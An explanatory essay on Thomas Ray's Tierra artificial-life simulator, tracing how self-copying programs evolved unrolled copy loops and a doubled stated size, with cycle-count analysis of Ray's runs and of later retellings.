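# Loop Unrolling in Tierra: How Self-Copying Programs Evolved an Optimization Nobody Wrote

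## How Tierra works and what Ray built into it

Tierra is a virtual computer, a computer simulated in software. The biologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990 to run short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time and memory. In some long runs, the descendants of a program that copied itself one instruction at a time evolved to copy two or three instructions on each pass through their copying loop, a technique called loop unrolling. Ray had not written an unrolled loop anywhere in the system, and it awarded no points for one.

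Ray (1995) reported such loops in two versions of Tierra with different machine languages. The original version is better documented. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes it in detail, including the full code of the program that started each run.

### Memory and language

Ray used the word "creature" for a self-copying program together with the block of memory it occupies and the small virtual processor that runs it. All the creatures in a run share one memory, which has room for about 60,000 instructions. Each processor has a pointer to the instruction it is executing, four registers (slots that hold one number each) and a small stack for storing numbers temporarily. Executing one instruction takes one cycle, and Ray counted how many cycles a copy took.

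Ray had already written a self-copying program for an ordinary computer, but the difficulty would be getting it to evolve. In October 1989, Ray visited researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute. Ray recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that most of them thought the plan would fail because standard machine languages are "brittle", meaning that changing a program at random produces junk. In response, Ray designed a new language with two features borrowed from molecular biology.

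Tierra's original language has a small vocabulary of 32 instructions. Five bits can form 32 patterns, so flipping a bit always turns one legal instruction into another. Ordinary machine languages include numbers in their instructions ("jump to address 4,017"), and each different number in effect makes a different instruction. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, nominally has ten instructions, but Ray estimated that it has about 10<sup>11</sup> when counted this way. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers. A creature that needs the number four has to build it by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get one, and then doubling it twice.

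The other borrowed feature is that jumps use patterns, because the lack of numbers means they cannot specify addresses. This resembles the way one protein finds another by its shape. The language has two do-nothing instructions, which can be written 0 and 1, and a short run of them forms a template. When a processor reaches a jump followed by 0001, Tierra searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary template, 1110, and execution resumes just after it. If Tierra finds no match within the search limit, generally 200 to 400 instructions, it sets an error flag and ignores the jump, so the program does not crash. Code can also move in memory, or gain an instruction in the middle, and its jumps may still reach the right place.

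Tierra's memory protection lets a creature write only in its own block and in one other block that it has reserved for an offspring. It can read and execute code anywhere in memory, so it can jump into a neighbour's code and run it. This is how parasites, creatures with no copying code of their own, came to reproduce.

### Processor time, death and error

Tierra's slicer shares out processor time by going round the creatures in a circle and letting each run for a certain number of cycles, called its slice. Ray could give every creature the same slice or make the slice depend on size. In the size-dependent setting, a creature of size *s* gets *s<sup>p</sup>* cycles per turn, where *p* is a power that Ray chose, so each of its instructions gets *s*<sup>*p*−1</sup> cycles. At *p* = 1, each instruction gets one cycle whatever the creature's size, so size gives no advantage. A lower power favours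 small creatures, and a higher one favours large creatures. "Size" here means the length of the creature's memory block, which is usually the length of its working code.

The rule for setting slice size affects how much a creature gains by shrinking. The program that started each run has 80 instructions and needs 839 cycles to make its first copy. The smallest self-copying creature that Ray saw evolve has 22 instructions and needs 146. If slices are equal and average 25 cycles, as they would under the sample settings in Ray's *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998), the large creature needs about 34 turns per copy and the small one about six, an advantage of nearly six to one. Equal slices reward anything that reduces the total cycles per copy, and shrinking is the obvious way to do that. If each creature's slice instead equals its size, the large creature needs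 about 10.5 turns and the small one 6.6, and the advantage drops to 1.6 to one. Proportional slices cancel the gain from shrinking, and the remaining advantage comes from the small creature spending fewer cycles on each instruction it copies.

The reaper starts killing creatures when they fill a set share of memory, typically 80%. A killed creature loses its block of memory and its processor, but its code stays in place until something overwrites it. The reaper uses a queue in which newborns join at the bottom and the creature at the top dies next. A creature generally moves up one place when one of its instructions fails, and down one place when it succeeds at either of two error-prone instructions. As a result, badly broken creatures die early and the rest tend to die of old age. Ray found that in a newly filled memory, most creatures reproduced only once before dying. Under those conditions,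 saving a few cycles can determine whether a creature produces a second offspring.

Errors enter in three ways:

- Tierra flips a random bit somewhere in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. Ray compared these flips to mutations from cosmic rays.
- It flips a bit in a freshly copied instruction about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For an 80-instruction creature, that means a copying error in roughly 3% to 8% of offspring.
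- Instructions occasionally misfire. "Add one", for instance, sometimes adds two, or nothing.

Later versions set these rates by generation. In the manual's sample settings, copying errors affect about one creature in eight per generation, background flips one in sixteen, and misfires one in thirty-two.

A bit flip changes an instruction but cannot by itself change a creature's length. Length changes when an error makes a creature mismeasure itself and reserve a block of the wrong size for its offspring. It can also change when parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between creatures. Evolution continued even after Ray switched mutation off to stop it.

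### The ancestor

Each run began with a single creature, the ancestor, which Ray had written by hand. Of its 80 instructions, 48 serve only to form its twelve templates.

The ancestor starts by measuring itself. It searches backward for the template that marks its beginning and forward for the one that marks its end, then subtracts the two addresses to get its size. It reserves a block of memory of that size and calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction then gives the offspring its own processor and ends the mother's write access to the block. The mother jumps back to the step where it reserves memory and begins again. Because it doesn't repeat the measurement, each later copy takes 813 cycles, compared with 839 for the first.

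Nearly all of this time goes on the copy loop, the block of code that the ancestor runs through once for every instruction it copies. A pass goes like this:

1. Copy one instruction from mother to offspring.
2. Take one off the count of instructions still to copy.
3. Test whether the count has reached zero, and leave the loop if it has.
4. Move the "write to" address on by one.
5. Move the "read from" address on by one.
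6. Jump back to the top.

Ray classed steps 3 and 6 as overhead and the other four as the work. A full pass takes ten cycles because the processor runs the six steps and also the four do-nothing instructions in the exit's template. Counting through Ray's listing gives 79 full passes and a last one of four cycles, or 794 cycles in all. That leaves 19 of the ancestor's 813 cycles for everything else it does, so any large saving has to come from changing the loop or giving it fewer instructions to copy.

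### What it means to unroll a loop

Suppose a clerk has 60 envelopes to stamp and works from a card that reads: stamp an envelope, check whether the tray is empty, and if not, go back to the top. If stamping takes three seconds and checking and returning together take two, the job takes 300 seconds, including 120 spent checking and returning.

If the card instead reads "stamp, stamp, stamp, check, go back," each pass takes eleven seconds, and twenty passes finish the tray in 220 seconds. The clerk stamps as many envelopes as before but checks the tray a third as often. This change is called loop unrolling. Programmers sometimes do it by hand, and compilers, which translate source code into machine code, can do it automatically.

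Unrolling makes the card longer, and the card goes wrong with 61 envelopes unless someone adds a line for the leftovers. On an ordinary computer, the extra length mostly just uses some memory. In Tierra it also takes time, because a creature has to copy its own code, including the unrolled loop, every time it reproduces. At the ancestor's rate, each additional instruction adds ten cycles to every copy. Unrolling helps only if the loop saves more cycles than its extra length adds.

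### What Ray designed and what Ray did not

The pressure to copy in fewer cycles follows fairly directly from the conditions Ray designed. The language tolerates random change well enough for small improvements to survive. The slicer limits each creature's processor time, and the reaper kills creatures as memory fills, so a creature that uses fewer cycles per copy can, other things being equal, leave more offspring before it dies. Ray wrote that Tierra's "implicit fitness function" would presumably favour creatures that replicate with less processor time.

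Ray also restricted how creatures could reproduce. By the 1998 version, a creature could not divide until it had copied enough instructions into its offspring's block, a threshold set at 70% of its own size in the sample settings. It could not reserve a block more than three times its own size, and its offspring had to have at least twelve instructions. Ray explained that without such limits, mutants tend to produce many empty or tiny offspring, or try to reserve all of the memory at once.

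Tierra, however, has no fitness function, the designer's formula that many evolutionary programs use to rate candidates and breed from the best. The slicer does not measure how efficient a creature's code is, either. In *Tierra*, Ray describes the ability to replicate as the only clearly defined fitness criterion imposed on the system. *Creativity in Evolution*, an outside account, likewise groups Ray's work with models in which selection arises from competition for limited resources such as memory and processor time, rather than from a goal set in advance.

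Ray did not write loop unrolling into the ancestor either. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, says that the ancestor began as a program for debugging the simulator, with no function beyond copying itself and no particular evolutionary potential built in. The listing supports this, since it contains a single copy instruction in a plain loop. The language has no command for unrolling, but repeating the ancestor's own copying steps inside the loop is enough to unroll it. The necessary instructions were therefore available, and random change had to arrange them into a working loop.

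In 1992 Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, in Messenger's *Digital Darwinism*, that apart from the requirements that creatures reproduce and be capable of open-ended evolution, nothing was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception is broad, and it includes Ray's decision that every instruction takes one cycle, whether it copies something, tests a counter or does nothing. A creature therefore saves as much time by skipping a test as by skipping any other instruction.

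## The creature that unrolled its copy loop and doubled its stated size

Ray let one run of the original version of Tierra continue for fifteen billion instructions. Ray did not study the run in detail but looked at one creature present at the end. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copy loop, while the ancestor copied one.

Tierra named this creature 72etq. The number is the size of its memory block, and the letters distinguish programs of that size, counting up from aaa. If Tierra assigned labels in its usual order, 72etq was the 3,215th program of size 72 it named. The creature's code is only 36 instructions long, half the length of its block. By the arithmetic below, this mismatch saved it more time than the unrolled loop did.

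### When Ray first reported it

Ray's 1991 book chapter, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the adaptations that had evolved by then, and none of them is an unrolled loop. The longest run it mentions lasted 2.86 billion instructions.

The earliest report seems to be in Ray's draft *Evolution and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992). The surviving copy has a file date of April 1992, but its cover note lists a seminar on September 20, 1991 as upcoming, so Ray had probably finished the draft by then. The draft still gives 2.86 billion instructions as the longest run, in a sentence that also appears in the book chapter, so Ray probably added the fifteen-billion-instruction run to an existing text.

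A paper with the same title, *Evolution and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1991), appeared in a volume of prize papers from an IBM supercomputing contest. It may not include the find, since the draft "contains more than any published paper", according to the cover note. Ray later reused the passage word for word in a web version, *an intricate adaptation* (1995).

### The two copy loops

Ray printed the ancestor's loop and 72etq's loop one after the other in an appendix. A pass through 72etq's loop goes like this:

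1. Copy one instruction, take three off the count, and move the "write to" and "read from" addresses on by one. A stray jump instruction, which Ray labelled "junk", sits in the middle of this and uses up a cycle.
2. Copy a second instruction, take one off the count, and move both addresses on.
3. Copy a third instruction, take one off the count, and flip the count's lowest bit. The count is always odd at this point, so the flip takes off one more.
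4. Test whether the count has reached zero, and leave the loop if it has.
5. Move both addresses on and jump back to the top.

Sorting the instructions by what they do gives the following cycle counts for one full pass:

| | Ancestor | 72etq |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an instruction | 1 | 3 |
| Moving the "write to" address | 1 | 3 |
| Moving the "read from" address | 1 | 3 |
| Reducing the count | 1 | 6 |
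| Testing for zero | 1 | 1 |
| Jumping back | 1 | 1 |
| Do-nothing template instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Junk | 0 | 1 |
| **Total cycles** | **10** | **18** |
| **Cycles per instruction copied** | **10** | **6** |

The ancestor runs through the four do-nothing instructions of its exit template even when it skips the exit jump itself.

A simple formula covers both loops:

cycles per copy = work + overhead ÷ number of repeats

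Work is done for every instruction copied, and overhead is done once per pass through the loop. The ancestor copies one instruction per pass, with four cycles of work and six of overhead (the test, the jump back and the four template instructions), so it uses 4 + 6 ÷ 1 = 10 cycles per instruction copied. 72etq copies three instructions per pass. Its work is five cycles per instruction, because it reduces the count twice for every copy, and its overhead is three cycles (the test, the jump back and the junk), so it uses 5 + 3 ÷ 3 = 6 cycles per instruction copied.

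### How much of the saving came from unrolling

Unrolling may not account for the whole drop from ten cycles to six, because another of Ray's creatures also reached six with a loop that copies only one instruction per pass.

The 22-instruction creature, Ray's smallest, is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of 72etq. It evolved in much shorter runs that favoured small creatures, and Ray's listing dates it to January 2, 1991. Most of its 5.75-fold advantage over the ancestor (146 cycles against 839) comes from having less to copy. The code shrank by a factor of 3.6, while cycles per instruction fell by a factor of about 1.6.

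The faster loop exits differently. Before it starts copying, the 22-instruction creature stores its starting address on its stack. When the count reaches zero, a "return" instruction sends the processor to that address. A return needs no template, so the processor has only one instruction to skip on earlier passes. This reduces the overhead from six cycles to two, so copying each instruction takes 4 + 2 = 6 cycles.

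72etq leaves its loop by a return instruction too. Its cost can therefore be built up from the ancestor's in four steps:

- Replacing the exit jump and its template with a return brings the cost from 10 cycles per copy to 6.
- Doing the work three times per pass brings it from 6 to 4⅔.
- The junk jump raises it to 5.
- The extra reductions of the count raise it to 6 again.

Counted this way, unrolling saved one and a third cycles per copy, and the new exit saved four. But these savings depend on the order of the changes. If the ancestor's loop had been unrolled first, with its wasteful exit still in place, each copy would have taken 4 + 6 ÷ 3 = 6 cycles, and changing the exit later would have saved only one and a third. Unrolling would have saved more if it came first, but nobody knows which change came first in 72etq's lineage, so there is no single right answer to how much unrolling contributed.

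Unrolling also lengthens the creature, because two additional rounds of copying steps take up eight instructions. For a 28-instruction creature, the extra length cancels the saving. With a plain loop at 6 cycles per copy, its loop takes 28 × 6 = 168 cycles. Unrolling the loop three times, with no junk, lengthens the creature to 36 instructions and cuts each copy to 4⅔ cycles, so the total is still 36 × 4⅔ = 168.

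The longer version had an advantage in the long run because the slicer was set to give each creature a slice equal to its size. The longer version would get 36 cycles per turn and the shorter one 28. The longer version finishes its loop in 4⅔ turns and the shorter one in 6. Under this setting, if a creature's block is the same length as its code, the number of turns it spends in its loop equals the number of cycles it needs to copy one instruction.

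### The doubled size

Before it reserves memory for an offspring, 72etq calculates its own size, as the ancestor does. It then runs a "shift left" instruction, which doubles the number by moving every bit one place to the left. The size of 36 becomes 72, so the creature reserves a block twice as long as its offspring needs.

Tierra bases a creature's time slice on the size of its memory block, so the offspring gets 72 cycles per turn, twice what it would get for its 36 instructions alone. The mother's slice doesn't change, because it depends on the block that its own mother reserved. But the offspring inherits the shift instruction, so it also doubles the block it reserves for its own offspring.

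Doubling its stated size would not help the creature by itself, because the copy loop uses the same number as its count. If 72etq subtracted one from the count for each instruction copied, it would copy its own 36 instructions and then the 36 that follow them in its block. At Ray's figure of five cycles per copy without the extra reductions, this would take 360 cycles, or five turns of 72 cycles. A creature with the same loop that reserved only 36 instructions would need 180 cycles, which is also five turns, because each of its turns would be 36 cycles.

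This is why 72etq reduces the count six times per pass while copying three instructions. The count falls from 72 to 66 after the first pass and reaches zero after 12, when the creature has copied 36 instructions, the full length of its code. At 18 cycles per pass, with the last slightly shorter, this takes just under 216 cycles, or three turns. The creature with an accurate stated size needs only 180 cycles, but they take five turns.

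Ray makes the same point by saying that, relatively speaking, 72etq uses only three cycles per instruction copied. By this measure, with the return exit already in place, unrolling cut the loop from six cycles to five, even counting the junk jump. Doubling the stated size then cut it from five to three.

Unrolling reduces the overhead of copying. Doubling the stated size raises the number of cycles per offspring from 180 to 216, but the creature still gains because it receives a larger share of processor time. Time slices proportional to size are neutral between large and small creatures only if each creature's block is full of its own code. If every creature received an equal slice, doubling the stated size would only have slowed reproduction.

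It also wastes memory. Half of each block only raises the creature's slice, so memory holds half as many of these creatures as it would if they reserved only what they needed. The population as a whole then produces fewer offspring. Suppose the memory has room for 300 creatures of accurate size, each of which reproduces every five turns. They produce 60 offspring per round of turns. The same space holds 150 doubled creatures, which reproduce every three turns and produce 50. (These figures count only the copy loop.) Even so, a doubled creature among accurate ones reproduces faster than its neighbours, and the reaper makes room for its oversized offspring by killing whichever creatures are at the top of the queue, so most of the harm falls on others.

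The trick also depended on settings that Ray did not report. The readme file for an early release, Tierra (1992), includes 72etq among its sample creatures and calls it "a phenomenal example of optimization through evolution". Under the sample settings in the same file, 72etq could not have reproduced. The 70% copying threshold, meant to prevent empty offspring, would have required a creature of size 72 to copy 51 instructions before dividing, and 72etq copies only 36, half its stated size. Templates also had to be at least three instructions long, but 72etq jumps back to the top of its loop using a template of one instruction. The long run must therefore have had looser limits, or none.

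### Ray's reading of the code

Ray found 72etq's code muddled, in a style no human would use "unless perhaps very intoxicated", but he also called the creature "a classic example of intricate design in evolution". Its algorithm was much more complex than the ancestor's but fit in less than half the space, which he took as evidence that evolution in Tierra could make programs more complex as well as shorter.

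The loop is more complex, but comparing the two creatures' lengths makes it look more impressive than it is. Without its 48 template instructions, the ancestor has only 32. The part of 72etq that Ray printed, 23 instructions covering the doubling and the loop, contains only two template instructions. Much of the shrinkage therefore came from cutting down templates, and all of 72etq, at 36 instructions, is slightly longer than the ancestor's 32 without templates.

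The bit flip in step 3 is a good example of the muddle. A programmer would subtract one with the instruction for it, as 72etq does five times in the same loop. For the sixth subtraction, 72etq instead flips the lowest bit, which subtracts one from an odd number but adds one to an even number. This works because the count starts each pass even, and five subtractions make it odd. In Tierra's machine code, the subtract-one instruction is 01010 and the bit flip is 00010, so a single mutation turns one into the other. The swap makes no difference at this point in the loop, so the flip may be an old subtraction that mutated harmlessly.

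Other parts are much easier to break. The loop checks for zero only after every third copy and has no code to handle leftover instructions, so the length of the code has to be a multiple of three. If the creature gained one instruction, its size would be 37 and its count would start at 74. The count would be 2 at one test and −4 at the next, so the loop would not stop where it should.

This kind of dependence puzzled Ray, who wondered how random bit flips could have produced the loop when "every component of the code must be in place" for it to function. For the doubling, at least, that seems too strong. If three of the six reductions had once been do-nothing instructions, the count would have fallen by three per pass, and the creature would have copied 72 instructions in six turns, which is slow but works. With a fourth reduction, the loop would have finished in four and a half turns. Five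 plain subtractions would have failed because 72 is not a multiple of five. But four subtractions followed by the bit flip alternately take three and five off the count, which still reaches zero in four and a half turns. One more subtraction gives the finished loop, which takes three turns. Each of these working versions is at least as fast as the one before.

The shift instruction also has a possible precedent. In a run that Ray described before the find, creatures had lost the template that marked their end. They measured the distance from their beginning to a template in the middle, then shifted the result left, doubling it, to get their full size. If a creature like that came to measure its whole length and kept the shift, it would reserve twice the memory it needed. Both this and the sequence of reductions above are guesses, and they show only that gradual routes to parts of 72etq's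 code were available.

Ray published nothing that would settle how 72etq's unrolled loop evolved. Tierra recorded the name of each saved program's immediate ancestor, so a family tree could in principle be reconstructed, but Ray gave none for 72etq and described no intermediate forms. His remark that the complexity arose "gradually over a long period of time" therefore rests on the length of the run and the appearance of the final code. The loop could have formed in the first billion instructions or the last, and in many small steps or a few large ones, perhaps when parasites moved blocks of code between creatures.

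Ray also did not report how common 72etq was or how many cycles it took to make a complete copy, although the listings for the ancestor and the 22-instruction creature both include that count. The 216 cycles above come from counting through the loop. One creature from one run is also not enough to show whether unrolling was likely or lucky. Ray could begin to address that question only with repeated runs in a different instruction set, described in *Complex Structures* (1995).

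## Eight repeated runs: when unrolling paid and when it did not

Ray's repeated runs used a newer machine language. In the summer of 1992, Ray and five colleagues met several times at the Santa Fe Institute to improve Tierra's original design. According to *Four Artificial Worlds*, they could not agree and ended up with three rival languages, which Ray programmed that August. Walter Tackett of Hughes Aircraft had proposed the one called instruction set four.

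Ray ran each new language eight times and the original one four times, but analysed the evolved copy loops only for instruction set four. He published the results in *Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality* (1994), which discusses the loops in the part titled *Complex Structures*. The eight runs differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Selection favoured small creatures, as it does when every creature gets an equal slice of processor time.

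### A shorter loop

The ancestor for instruction set four has 82 instructions and needs 688 cycles to copy itself. Its copy loop is simpler than the original ancestor's because the copy instruction computes the read and write addresses by adding the count to two fixed starting addresses. Subtracting one from the count therefore moves both addresses, and the creature copies itself from its last instruction to its first.

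That leaves two steps of work (reduce the count, copy) and two of overhead (test for zero, jump back). The formula used for 72etq adds the work to the overhead divided by the number of repeats, so a plain loop takes 2 + 2 = 4 cycles per instruction copied, a doubled loop takes 3, and a tripled loop takes 2⅔. The ancestor's loop takes 8 because it has the same wasteful four-instruction exit template as the original ancestor's.

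Unrolling saves much more in instruction set four than in the original language because each extra round of work adds two instructions instead of four. For a 22-instruction creature in the original language with the low-overhead exit, doubling the loop would save only two cycles (22 × 6 = 132 against 26 × 5 = 130). In instruction set four, the same change would save sixteen (22 × 4 = 88 against 24 × 3 = 72).

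### What evolved

In all eight runs the creatures shrank and then stopped shrinking. *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* reports that they took about 350 to 2,000 generations to reach the final plateau, with long standstills between sudden changes. Ray took one creature of the smallest size that evolved in each run and divided the number of cycles it needed to replicate by its size. He called the result its efficiency, and a lower number is better.

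| Run | Creature | Cycles per instruction copied | Copies per pass | Code printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R6 | 43crg | 3.33 | 3 | |
| R4 | 35bfj | 3.49 | 3 | yes |
| R3 | 26ayz | 3.73 | 2 | |
| R5 | 24aah | 3.96 | 2 | yes |
| R2 | 23awn | 4.96 | 1 | yes |
| R1 | 23api | 5.04 | 1 | |
| R7 | 23aod | 5.09 | 1 | |
| R0 | 26abk | 5.19 | 1 | |
| – | 82aaa (ancestor) | 8.39 | 1 | yes |

Four of the eight creatures had unrolled loops, two doubled and two tripled. Tierra could therefore produce unrolled loops more than once and in more than one language, so 72etq was not a one-off. Eight runs are too few to show much about how often this happens, since four out of eight is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The table may also miss some cases because it shows only one creature of the smallest size from each run. A run that ended with a plain loop could also have held a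 longer, unrolled creature.

The measured figures are all higher than the formula gives: about 5 instead of 4 for the plain loops, 3.7 to 4.0 instead of 3 for the doubled ones, and 3.3 to 3.5 instead of 2⅔ for the tripled ones. The difference is the time a creature spends outside its loop, measuring itself, reserving memory and dividing. A hand count of Ray's listings gives 688 cycles for the ancestor, 114 for 23awn and 95 for 24aah, which agree with the table, and 124 for 35bfj, two more than the table implies.

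### Ray's argument about local optima

The final sizes ranged from 23 to 43 instructions. *Complex Structures* acknowledges an obvious explanation, that some runs got stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. If so, 23 is the best size any run found, and the run that ended at 43 did badly.

Ray suggested a different reading. With one exception (26abk), the larger creatures used the least computation per instruction copied, using more intricate loops. In a summary from the same year in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, Ray (1994) described them as having optimized "through efficiency rather than size".

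But equal slices favor creatures that need fewer total cycles per offspring, not fewer cycles per instruction. Ray opens the discussion with the same standard, defining optimization as finding programs that need less processor time to replicate. Ray printed that total for only three of the nine creatures, but multiplying efficiency by size gives the rest. The comparison below, which is not in Ray's paper, splits each total using the loop formula and assumes that the loops Ray didn't print contain no junk.

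| Creature | Copies per pass | Total cycles | In the loop | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24aah | 2 | 95 | 72 | 23 |
| 26ayz | 2 | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| 23awn | 1 | 114 | 92 | 22 |
| 23api | 1 | 116 | 92 | 24 |
| 23aod | 1 | 117 | 92 | 25 |
| 35bfj | 3 | 122 | 93 | 29 |
| 26abk | 1 | 135 | 104 | 31 |
| 43crg | 3 | 143 | 115 | 28 |

Doubling the loop helped, since both creatures with doubled loops copied themselves faster than all four with plain loops, including the three that were smaller than either of them. But 43crg, which had the best figure per instruction, was the slowest of the eight. 24aah made three copies of itself in the time 43crg took to make two.

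Part of the problem is that dividing by size favors longer creatures. Suppose 23awn gained twenty instructions that it copied but never ran. Each would add four cycles, so the total would rise from 114 to 194. Yet the cycles per instruction would fall from 4.96 to 4.51, an improvement by Ray's index, because the fixed number of cycles the creature spends measuring itself and dividing would be spread over more code.

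Ray's index would be the right one if slices were proportional to size, as in the run that produced 72etq. There, 43crg would win, replicating in 3.33 turns against 3.96 for 24aah. But the slices would have to be nearly proportional to size. The slicer's power setting is zero for equal slices, and 24aah stays ahead of 43crg until the power reaches about 0.7.

Ray's argument is half right. Size alone is a poor guide to which runs did well, and the runs that ended at sizes 24 and 26 with doubled loops were not inferior to the ones that reached 23. The three smallest creatures, including 23awn, needed about 20% more cycles than 24aah. But the argument fails for the two largest creatures, which were slower than most of the others. Measured by total cycles, six of the eight runs stopped short of the efficiency the other two reached from the same ancestor.

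Ray reported some of the figures that show this. The 24-instruction creature needed 7.24 times fewer cycles than the ancestor, and the 43-instruction one needed 4.81 times fewer. He also gave the gains per instruction, which were larger for the 43-instruction creature (2.52-fold) than for the 24-instruction one (2.12-fold). Ray's later account (1996), in *efficient code*, gave only the per-instruction figures.

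Each of these creatures competed only with others in its own run, and Ray did not report putting the eight end products together in one memory. Based on the totals, 24aah should win such a contest under equal slices, but other creatures' code or execution errors could affect the result.

### How a run could get stuck

Ray found that running the system longer produced no significant further evolution. However, the printed code shows directly that better solutions were nearby in at least three cases.

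23awn has a plain loop. Adding one more "reduce the count" and one more "copy" just after the exit would give a 25-instruction creature that copies two instructions per pass and needs 98 cycles instead of 114. But with only the extra copy instruction, the creature would copy everything twice and take longer, and with only the extra subtraction, it would skip every other instruction and produce broken offspring. Unless both arrive together, the creature has to get through a stage in which it is worse off, so 23awn is at a local optimum, at least along this route.

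The same addition would turn 24aah into a 26-instruction creature with a tripled loop and reduce its total from 95 cycles to 93. Tripling itself therefore still helps, but only very slightly, because the first extra round has already removed half the overhead. A fourth round would make the loop slightly slower. For a creature that would have 22 instructions with a plain loop, the loop takes 88 cycles plain, 72 doubled, about 69 tripled and 70 quadrupled. This may be why no run ended with a loop unrolled four times, although with eight runs that could also be chance.

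35bfj was slow because of the code outside its loop. It is eleven instructions longer than 24aah, and only two of those are in the loop. The other nine come before the loop and include several that Ray marked as dummies and a second request for memory that always fails. Without those nine, 35bfj would have the same size and loop as the 93-cycle creature above.

35bfj could not easily drop instructions one at a time. Its loop copies two instructions, tests for zero, copies a third and jumps back. The count is zero at the test only if the creature's size leaves a remainder of two when divided by three. Thirty-five does, but with a size of 34 or 33 the count would pass zero between tests and the loop would miss its exit. The next workable sizes down are 32, 29 and 26. The size of 43crg leaves a remainder of one, which would fit a loop that tests after the first copy, but Ray did not print its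 code.

Another Tierra experiment shows this sort of constraint with a different optimization. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, let a creature divide its copying among several processors. Creatures typically shrank by two instructions at a time with two processors, and by four with four. The first four-processor creatures had 52 instructions, fifteen of which did nothing, but they still displaced two-processor creatures of 44 instructions because they replicated faster. Over several hundred million cycles, their size then fell to 48, 44 and finally 40 instructions, and they lost only useless code.

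That experiment also makes it harder to say that 35bfj was permanently stuck. It could in principle have lost its surplus code three instructions at a time, but Ray's runs may have been too short, or its population too uniform, for the right accident to happen.

### Unrolling in other people's runs

Chris Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, saw unrolled loops in a separate set of Tierra runs. In *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, Adami (1995) used a slightly altered version of instruction set four and an 82-instruction ancestor much like Ray's. He wanted to see whether creatures would evolve the ability to add two numbers, and gave them extra processor time for it. Time slices otherwise favored neither large nor small creatures, though Adami reduced them for creatures carrying a lot of code they never ran.

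In the run that Adami describes most fully, the dominant creatures had a doubled loop after about 80 million instructions and a tripled one after 185 million. Addition came much later, at 453 million. Unrolling earned no bonus, so the gain came from faster replication. Adami writes that the doubling "literally halves" the time to produce an offspring. Unrolling alone cannot save quite that much, since it would cut eight cycles to five in a loop like that of Ray's ancestor. Some other saving probably arrived at about the same time.

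Adami also printed a doubled loop from a different run, in a creature of 71 instructions. The loop tests for zero after the first of its two copies, which suits an odd size. The same arrangement would have sped up 23awn, and Adami's example shows that evolution could reach it, even if Ray's run R2 didn't.

Adami did these runs for a different purpose from Ray's, but with the same software and nearly the same language and ancestor. They don't establish how common unrolling is. Adami did 80 runs, ten at each of eight mutation rates, and says that creatures "quickly discover" the technique, but gives no count. The paper supports the idea that Tierra populations get trapped. One run stayed at the same low level of fitness until about 1.9 billion instructions, and Adami stopped many others before their populations had learned to add. He expected that a larger memory, holding a more varied population,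 would shorten such waits.

Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra, offered a test of that expectation. Its creatures live on a grid and compete mainly with their neighbours, so a successful type spreads more slowly and variety lasts longer. Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, used a language similar to instruction set four and found very few trapped populations. They do not mention unrolled loops. Neither does *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, by Ofria, Adami and colleagues, which reports 200 trials in each of several environments. The one evolved program it describes in detail has 99 instructions and runs its copy loop 99 times, once for each instruction. That program evolved to earn extra processor time by doing logic operations, in an experiment on something else, so this single example is weak evidence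 of how often Avida's creatures unroll their loops.

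## How the story was retold and what it is used to argue

Two popular writers retold the story of 72etq soon after Ray reported it, and each included only half of it. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, named the creature and reported that it used a sophisticated technique called unrolling the loop, but he credited the technique with letting 72etq run on 36 instructions, half its apparent size. Unrolling makes a program longer, and the gap between 36 and 72 comes from the doubled size, which Levy did not mention. His error may come from the name, because he explained the number in it as a count of instructions rather than the size of the memory block.

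Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* (1994) describes a "diabolically clever" creature of 36 instructions that measured itself correctly, doubled the result, and so collected the processor time due to a creature of 72. Kelly leaves out the unrolled loop and the extra subtractions that stop the creature from copying 72 instructions. Doubling alone gains nothing, but a reader of his account would think that one added instruction was enough.

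Kelly adds two details that are not in Ray's paper. He dates the creature to about 11 billion instructions into the run, and he writes, "Naturally this mutation swept through the system." Kelly interviewed Ray, who may have supplied the date. The claim about the mutation's spread looks more like Kelly's inference. It is reasonable, since the finished trick made copying faster, but Ray did not report how common 72etq was.

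Kelly used Tierra to support a larger claim, that "What humans can't engineer, evolution can." His main evidence was the 22-instruction creature. Ray told him he had hoped evolution might trim the 80-instruction ancestor to about 75, and had found the 22-instruction creature the next morning. A student at MIT who had read Ray's explanation but not the code tried to write a 22-instruction version by hand and got no lower than 31 instructions.

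One student's attempt is weak evidence of what humans can't do, and the comparison with the ancestor is even weaker. Ray told Kelly that 80 instructions was the best he could come up with, but in his own paper he concedes that the ancestor was "not a particularly clever one".

### Why parasites became the usual example

Most later accounts leave out both halves of 72etq's story. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for first-hand stories of evolving programs that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in four groups:

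- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. Simulated creatures bred for speed, for instance, grew tall and fell over.
- **Unintended debugging:** the evolved solution exploited a bug. One tic-tac-toe player won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.
- **Exceeded expectations:** the solution was legitimate but better or stranger than the experimenter had thought possible. A six-legged robot, asked to walk without its feet touching the ground, walked on its elbows.
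- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembled something in nature.

Tierra appears in the last group, under the heading "Evolution of Parasitism". The entry covers parasites, hosts that resisted them and several further rounds of exploitation, but it doesn't mention the unrolled loop or the doubled size. Ray probably chose parasitism himself, since he is one of the paper's authors and the organizers made everyone behind a selected story an author.

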